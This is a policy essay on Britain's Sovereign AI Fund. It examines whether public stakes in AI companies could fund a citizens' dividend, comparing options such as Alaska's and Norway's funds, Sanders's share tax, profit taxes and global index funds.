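A fund needs assets before it can pay a worthwhile dividend. The state can borrow to buy them, use tax revenue, or take shares in return for something a company wants. The fund then has to wait for the assets to produce cash. Mature companies often pay dividends, but start-ups tend to reinvest any profit, so their investors usually get nothing until the start-up joins the stock market or another company buys it. This can take ten years or more. Someone then has to decide how much the fund pays out and who gets it.

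Permanent funds usually have a rule for how much to pay out. If a fund earns 6.5% a year and inflation is 2.5%, it can pay out about 4% a year and still keep up with prices.

Powell and Jung want the public to own a stake because nobody knows whether AI's biggest profits will go to the companies that build the models or to those that use them. They cite the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who see equity stakes as partial insurance against this uncertainty. If AI replaces many workers, the Treasury will collect less tax on wages, but the state's shares in the companies that gain will be worth more. Powell and Jung also cite Anthropic, which in October 2025 suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

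IPPR was arguing for something similar before the AI boom. In 2017 Carys Roberts, who later ran the think tank, and Mathew Lawrence proposed a citizens' wealth fund to spread the ownership of capital more widely. Under a fuller version the next year, the fund had a target of £186 billion by 2030 and would have paid everyone £10,000 at age 25. The money would have come from taxes on wealth, sales of state assets and some borrowing. Powell and Jung don't specify a target size, source of money or level of payment for their AI fund.

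### The existing fund

In *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the fund buys shares through British Technology Investments Ltd, a government-owned company. An independent committee makes the vast majority of investment decisions, and the company's board can decide exceptional cases.

The government will judge the fund mainly by whether it grows important AI companies, keeps them in Britain and attracts private capital. Because the state owns the investment company, any profit ultimately belongs to the taxpayer. But Narayan did not list payments to households among the fund's aims, so the returns will probably stay in the fund or go to the Treasury.

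The fund also does much more than buy shares:

| Support | Terms | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Usually £1 million to £10 million, on market terms | Shares |
| Computing | Up to 1 million hours of processor time, free | An option to invest in some of the companies |
| Research awards | Up to £10 million for datasets and automated laboratories | Resources that other companies can use |
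| Public contracts | Up to £100 million across the scheme | A product, but not the intellectual property |

The terms come from the website of Sovereign AI and two of its pages, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) and *Offer Beyond Investment*.

The non-share support takes up much of the budget. In June Narayan described the £500 million as covering computing, research and procurement as well as equity. The UK government had announced a £282 million offer for research and development at the launch. If that came out of the original £500 million, £218 million was left for everything else. Adding the new £60 million, which HM Treasury has earmarked for direct investment, would bring the total available for shares to at most £278 million, or about £4 for each of Britain's 70 million residents. (The fund's website now gives its size as more than £600 million, which is higher than the sum of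 the two announcements.)

#### Free computing and the option to invest

Some companies gave an option to invest in them in return for computing time. The fund still has to pay for the shares when it uses that option, and the public gains only if the shares later rise in value.

Ministers could have asked for shares in return for the computing time itself. Suppose a start-up worth £20 million receives a million processor hours that would cost £2 million to rent. An investor who put in £2 million in cash would own 2/22 of the company, or about 9%, and the state could ask for the same stake. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* similarly proposes that companies using national computing infrastructure contribute equity to a Citizens' Ownership Fund.

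The state has a strong bargaining position. According to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), the fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million hours of compute in three months. Some applicants would no doubt refuse to give up 9% of their company, but enough others would probably accept to keep the machines in use.

#### Callosum and Fractile

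The fund's first investment was in Callosum, a London company whose software lets different kinds of AI chip work together. The size of its stake is secret, and EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reports that the fund doesn't comment on what it pays for investments. The fund is spending public money, unlike private investors, who often keep such details quiet too. If ministers ever promise a dividend, people will need to know what the fund owns and what it paid.

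In November the fund invested in Fractile, which designs chips in London and Bristol. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) describes a funding round of more than £500 million that valued Fractile at over £5 billion. At that price, £10 million, the most the fund usually invests, would buy no more than 0.2% of the company. If Fractile's value then rose to £50 billion and it issued no more shares, the fund would make £90 million, or £1.29 for each resident.

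Corporation tax could bring in far more than the stake. If Fractile one day made £1 billion a year in taxable British profits, the Treasury would collect £250 million at the main rate. A 0.2% share of the remaining £750 million would be £1.5 million. Whether Fractile stays in Britain and pays tax here therefore matters much more to the public finances than a stake of this size.

### American owners and missing conditions

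The fund may be doing too little to keep companies in Britain. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, reported freedom-of-information responses obtained by The New Contract, where he works. More than a third of the companies the fund had backed by July were US-owned, and the government had attached no conditions to the investments. Darling concluded that the state could not stop the companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to an American technology giant.

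The finding is awkward for a sovereign AI fund, but the fraction is hard to interpret. The fund had backed few companies by then, so a third may mean only a handful. "US-owned" could describe a subsidiary of a large American company or a start-up whose British founders registered it in Delaware because American investors prefer that. Such a start-up might still do all its work in Britain.

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block the takeover of a British AI company if it threatens national security. But they can't use the act just to keep profits in Britain, and it wouldn't stop a company from gradually moving its engineers to California.

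It is unclear whether ministers replied to Darling. They had already faced a similar question in the House of Lords on 1 June, when a peer asked how they would keep start-ups in Britain once the companies needed more money. According to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), the minister said the government wanted Britain to be the best place "to start, to scale and to stay", and mentioned public computing, procurement and AI growth zones. The fund also offers to pay the legal fees of start-ups that want to become UK limited companies, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. These measures give companies reasons to stay, but a company can accept the help and still leave.

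Other countries ask for more. The law firm Bristows notes that national investment funds often seek commitments to keep research centres in the country. A start-up that can't move or sell to the highest bidder is worth less to its other investors, so the best companies may turn down state money that comes with such terms. That is a reasonable argument against strict conditions on shares the fund buys at the market price, but a weaker one against conditions on free computing time, which no private investor is offering.

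The fund's aims of earning a return and keeping technology British can also conflict. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for about £400 million. If the state had owned 5%, it would have received £20 million, or about 30p per resident, and lost its claim on everything DeepMind did afterwards. A manager seeking the best immediate return might have welcomed the sale even though it put the technology under foreign ownership.

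### What £560 million could pay

The table shows what funds of different sizes could pay each year at 4%. It is only an illustration, and is based on the generous assumption that the whole £560 million is invested in shares.

| Size of fund | Total paid each year | Per resident | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| £560 million (today's fund, £8 per resident) | £22 million | 32p | 41p |
| £5.6 billion (ten times larger) | £224 million | £3.20 | £4.07 |
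| £1.4 trillion | £55 billion | £786 | £1,000 |

Growing tenfold would be a remarkable result. Venture funds rely on a few big successes to cover many failures. Suppose a fund puts £5 million into each of 50 companies. Half of them fail, 15 return the original money, nine return three times the original money and one returns 50 times. The fund would turn £250 million into £460 million, or about 6.3% a year over ten years. More than half the final sum would come from one company, and if that company had also failed, the fund would have lost £40 million.

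So a dividend from start-ups would be small, late and unpredictable. The £224 million in the second row could instead go on transition support, as Powell and Jung also suggest, and pay for 44,800 training courses at £5,000 each. But people need retraining when they lose their jobs, which may be years before a start-up is ready to sell. Ministers would have to pay for the support from taxes and treat any return from the fund as a bonus.

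If the chancellor put in £10 billion a year and the fund grew by 5% a year above inflation, it would take about 42 years to reach the £1.4 trillion in the third row.

#### Building a fund with borrowed money

A government that already runs a deficit may be tempted to borrow money to invest through the fund. The public then gains only the difference between what the fund earns and what the government pays in interest. For a fund of size F, with a return r and an interest rate i, that is F × (r − i) a year.

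If the government borrowed £560 million at 5% and earned 7%, it would gain £11.2 million a year, or 16p per resident. If it earned only 5%, it would gain nothing, even though the fund could still report a profit of £28 million. If the fund paid that profit out as a dividend, taxpayers would have to cover the £28 million of interest on the debt.

At the larger size, interest on £1.4 trillion would cost about £69 billion a year, more than the £55 billion dividend. The fund would have to earn 9% a year to cover both. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, has averaged about 6.5% since 1998. With the same return, a British fund that borrowed at 5% would have about £21 billion a year to pay out, or £375 per adult. It would also have to withstand years like 2022, when Norway's fund lost 14%. A similar loss would have cost the British fund more than £190 billion, and it would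 still have owed the full debt.

Borrowing to invest can still make sense if the returns are high enough, and in the start-up example above they would be slightly above 5%. But taxpayers bear the risk, and some of them will also be losing work to AI.

### Alaska, Norway and the North Sea

The best-known public wealth funds avoided this problem because they began with oil revenue. Voters set up the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil royalties, and it has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund has more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, while Britain's has £8 per resident.

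Alaska has shown that a government can pay a citizens' dividend for decades, although the amount varies a lot. A bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, which included extra help with energy costs, and $1,312 in 2023. The state's politicians argue about the dividend almost every year, because since 2018 they have also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services. A recent dividend of $1,000 was less than 1% of the fund's value per resident. The NHS and schools would also compete for a British fund's earnings, so £1.4 trillion might not guarantee everyone £1,000.

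Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad, and the government spends about 3% of the fund's value each year through the ordinary budget rather than paying individuals a dividend. The fund is worth more than 20 trillion kroner (roughly £1.5 trillion), close to what Britain would need for the £1,000 dividend. But Norway has fewer than six million people, and building the fund took three decades of oil and gas income. More than half of the fund's value has come from investment returns, so starting early made a big difference.

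Britain also had oil, but governments in the 1980s spent the revenue as it came in, partly on unemployment benefits and partly on keeping other taxes down. Byrne (2026), in *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, says the country must not repeat that mistake with AI. In 2008 John Hawksworth, an economist at the accountancy firm PwC, estimated that a fund built from the oil revenue would by then have been worth about £450 billion, or about £7,400 per resident. Paying out 4% a year would have given each resident nearly £300.

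Calling the oil money "squandered" overlooks that saving it would have required higher taxes, lower spending or more debt in the 1980s. If the government had borrowed more, the interest would have cancelled out much of the gain. Norway could save because it had about as much oil as Britain and less than a tenth of the population.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the British state doesn't own the AI models that British companies rent from firms in California. It did own the oil under its part of the North Sea, so companies needed its permission to extract the oil and it could charge them for every barrel.

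### Stakes in return for power, land and data

Byrne's plan can be read as a search for things the state owns that AI companies need. He would expand the Sovereign AI Fund into a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when public capital, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private wealth. His examples include grid connections, planning permission, public computing and research, and government contracts.

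Grid connections are probably the most valuable. Byrne reports that companies such as Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033. If a data centre would make £100 million a year, connecting it in 2029 instead would be worth up to £400 million to its owner. The state could ask for part of that without having to borrow.

Shetland offers a precedent. When oil companies wanted to build a terminal at Sullom Voe in the 1970s, Shetland didn't own the oil but controlled the best place to land it, so its council was able to negotiate payments for the disturbance. A charitable trust invested the money. The trust has several hundred million pounds for about 23,000 people, and has used its income to support services such as care for the elderly and leisure centres.

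Companies have more choice about where to build data centres, which limits what Britain can charge. If the state collected £100,000 a year for each megawatt of data-centre capacity, and companies built 5,000 megawatts, it would raise £500 million a year. A fund that invested all of it and earned 4% above inflation would have almost £15 billion after 20 years and could pay each resident about £8.50 a year. A higher charge would raise more until companies started building in France or Norway instead.

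The state would also have to be careful about which company it took shares in. An American technology group could put its British data centre in a subsidiary that earns a small fixed fee from its parent, while the profits from the AI go elsewhere. A 10% stake in that subsidiary would earn the state very little. For data centres, a yearly rent would be simpler and harder to avoid. Shares make more sense for a young British company that can't afford to pay cash for public data or computing.

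### Sanders and half of the AI companies

Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a much larger share. Fortune (2026) describes his plan as a one-time 50% tax on the stock of American AI companies, paid in shares. According to another Fortune article, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest in them. Broadband Breakfast reports that if a company also has other businesses, the public would own a stake only in the AI part.

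In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders' office values the fund at $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American, so the sums are right if the valuation holds. But fast-growing companies rarely pay out 5% of their value in cash each year, so the fund would probably have to sell shares. Selling hundreds of billions of dollars' worth every year could push down the price.

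Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is partly true, because the government would not have paid for the shares and so would have no debt from buying them. But people who had come to rely on $1,000 a year would get less.

That difference matters because AI shares may be overpriced. Prospect points to circular deals in which Nvidia invests in AI companies that then use the money to buy its chips, and warns that the state might be accepting stakes in wildly expensive businesses. It suggests this could be why Sam Altman has offered 5% of OpenAI to an American wealth fund. If the shares lose their value, a government that borrowed to buy them still has to repay the debt, while one that got them for nothing doesn't have that risk.

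Britain couldn't copy Sanders's plan, because it has no power to take half the shares of a company in San Francisco and, as Darling says, it lacks the companies at home to make the idea worth discussing. The bill would also cost some British people money. A pension fund in Leeds with £1,000 of shares in a pure AI company would have about £500 left after the tax, and the dividends would go to Americans.

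### Tax or a global index fund

Taxing profits is another way for the public to share in them. A 25% tax gives the state the same cash as owning a quarter of a company that pays out all its profits, and the state doesn't have to buy shares. The tax also covers every profitable company, so the state doesn't have to guess which ones will succeed.

Lib Dem Voice prefers ownership to taxation because it gives the public a permanent stake from the start. Shares also rise as soon as investors expect future profits, whereas a company that makes no profit for ten years pays no corporation tax in that time. However, a fund earns money only from the shares it owns, while the state can tax British companies it has never invested in.

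Foreign companies' profits are hard to tax because the companies can report much of them outside Britain. Britain could tax their British sales instead. The digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenue of large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces, raised about £800 million in 2024–25, or about £11 per resident. That is more than the whole Sovereign AI Fund. A similar tax on AI services could raise money much sooner than a venture fund. British customers might pay some of it through higher prices, and the American government, which has long objected to the digital services tax, would probably object to this one.

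The state could also buy shares in foreign AI companies on the stock market. An index fund holds shares in every large listed company, in proportion to the company's size. Norway's fund works in much the same way and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, with Nvidia and Microsoft among its largest holdings. Norway has no leading AI developer, but through the fund its citizens own a far bigger stake in AI companies than the British state does.

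Powell and Jung's own argument supports an index fund over a fund for British start-ups. If nobody knows whether AI developers or their customers will make the money, the safest course is to own some of both, in many countries. A few dozen British start-ups would be poor insurance, because they could all fail while American companies take over the work and the profits. An index fund would miss companies until they joined the stock market.

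However, it would not make Britain less dependent on foreign technology or create any jobs in Bristol. A small fund would also stay small. If £560 million grew by 5% a year above inflation for ten years, it would reach about £910 million and pay each resident 52p a year.

### Choosing and regulating companies

Free-market critics doubt that ministers can pick winners, and some evidence from Britain supports them. In 2020 the government spent about £400 million to help rescue the satellite company OneWeb, after the senior official in the business department doubted that it was value for money and asked for a formal instruction. OneWeb later merged with the French company Eutelsat, whose shares had lost more than half their value by the end of 2024.

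The Sovereign AI Fund has better protection against this. An independent committee makes most of the decisions, and the fund invests alongside private firms on similar terms. In Fractile's case, those firms included CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company. But a company that can raise hundreds of millions from such investors may not need the state's money. Public money often makes the most difference to companies that private investors have turned down, and those will be riskier on average.

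A public fund should expect some failures. In 2009 the US government guaranteed a loan of $535 million to Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt two years later. In 2010 it lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan with interest in 2013. Taxpayers lost most of the Solyndra loan but had no shares in Tesla to make up for it when Tesla became one of the most valuable companies in the world. This is a good argument for taking equity when the state is going to support risky companies anyway, but not for supporting more of them.

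The fund's size may be a bigger weakness than its investment judgement. In *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, the law firm Travers Smith calls the original £500 million modest and says Britain has not been short of money for companies at the earliest stage. It compares the fund with the EU's planned €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which will invest €100 million or more at a time. The two funds are fairly close in size per head, at about €11 for each EU resident and £8 for each British resident. But a fund that invests £10 million at a time can do little for a company that needs £500 million, which is the stage when American investors tend to take over.

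#### A regulator that owns shares

A government that owns part of an industry may also be reluctant to regulate it, especially if its stake is large. Any fund big enough to pay a good dividend would create a serious conflict of interest. Suppose a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%. The British fund would lose £56 million, or 80p per resident, which is too little to sway a minister. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 for each American, and the yearly dividend would fall by about $100. A politician who proposed the rule would have to explain that to voters.

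Supporters of the Sanders bill see ownership as a way to control companies. The academics who devised the tax write in LPE Project that it would make the public "owners with a voice" inside the largest AI firms. A public shareholder could, for example, vote against a director who had ignored safety warnings. But it could also vote for whatever raised the dividend. The commission's members would depend on the president and the Senate for their jobs.

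The problem has already come up in Britain on a small scale, over copyright. In the Lords debate in June, a peer asked ministers to promise that the fund would not support companies that train AI on copyrighted work without a licence, including abroad. The minister replied that companies had to comply with applicable UK law, which doesn't settle what happens if they train in another country. The government is deciding how strict copyright law should be while it owns shares in companies that may benefit from weaker rules. Its stakes are too small to explain its delay in deciding, but novelists could reasonably be suspicious.

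Ministers could reduce the conflict by giving the shares to an independent fund that can't lobby them, or by holding non-voting shares. An index fund would help too, because a rule that hurt AI developers might help publishers and other companies the fund also owned.

### How much control Britain can gain

IPPR returned to the question of ownership on 11 November, the day the Fractile investment was announced, with *Locked in*, by Powell, Nayana Prakash and Jung. The paper is more about control than dividends. It warns that the United States has already restricted access to the most advanced AI and asked companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. A future American government might cut off systems that British hospitals or banks rely on.

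Some people think Britain should accept its dependence and negotiate the best access it can get. Others want it to build technology that other countries need in return. The Netherlands has this kind of power through ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Powell and her colleagues think Britain is unlikely to control a technology like this alone, even with ambitious reform. They recommend working with other middle powers, because as a group they might become too important to cut off.

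The fund says it wants to build a "sovereign edge" in a few fields where Britain is strong, rather than a "sovereign wall". Ministers don't claim that it can make Britain self-sufficient, and they told the Lords that it was not meant to replace foreign cloud providers. If Fractile's chips became essential to AI companies around the world, Britain would gain bargaining power, but only if the company and its engineers were still in the country. A stake of 0.2% could not keep them there, so ministers would have to rely on takeover law or on conditions agreed in advance.

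Shares in American companies would give Britain even less control. Norway can collect dividends from Microsoft, but its shares wouldn't entitle it to any computing power if the US government restricted exports. A British government that wanted both income and security would need separate investments for each.

Pooling money with other countries could solve part of the problem of size. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea each put in £2 billion, a joint fund could afford stakes of £100 million or more in the companies that all four needed. The four governments would then have to agree on where those companies put their factories and laboratories, which would be harder than dividing the profits.
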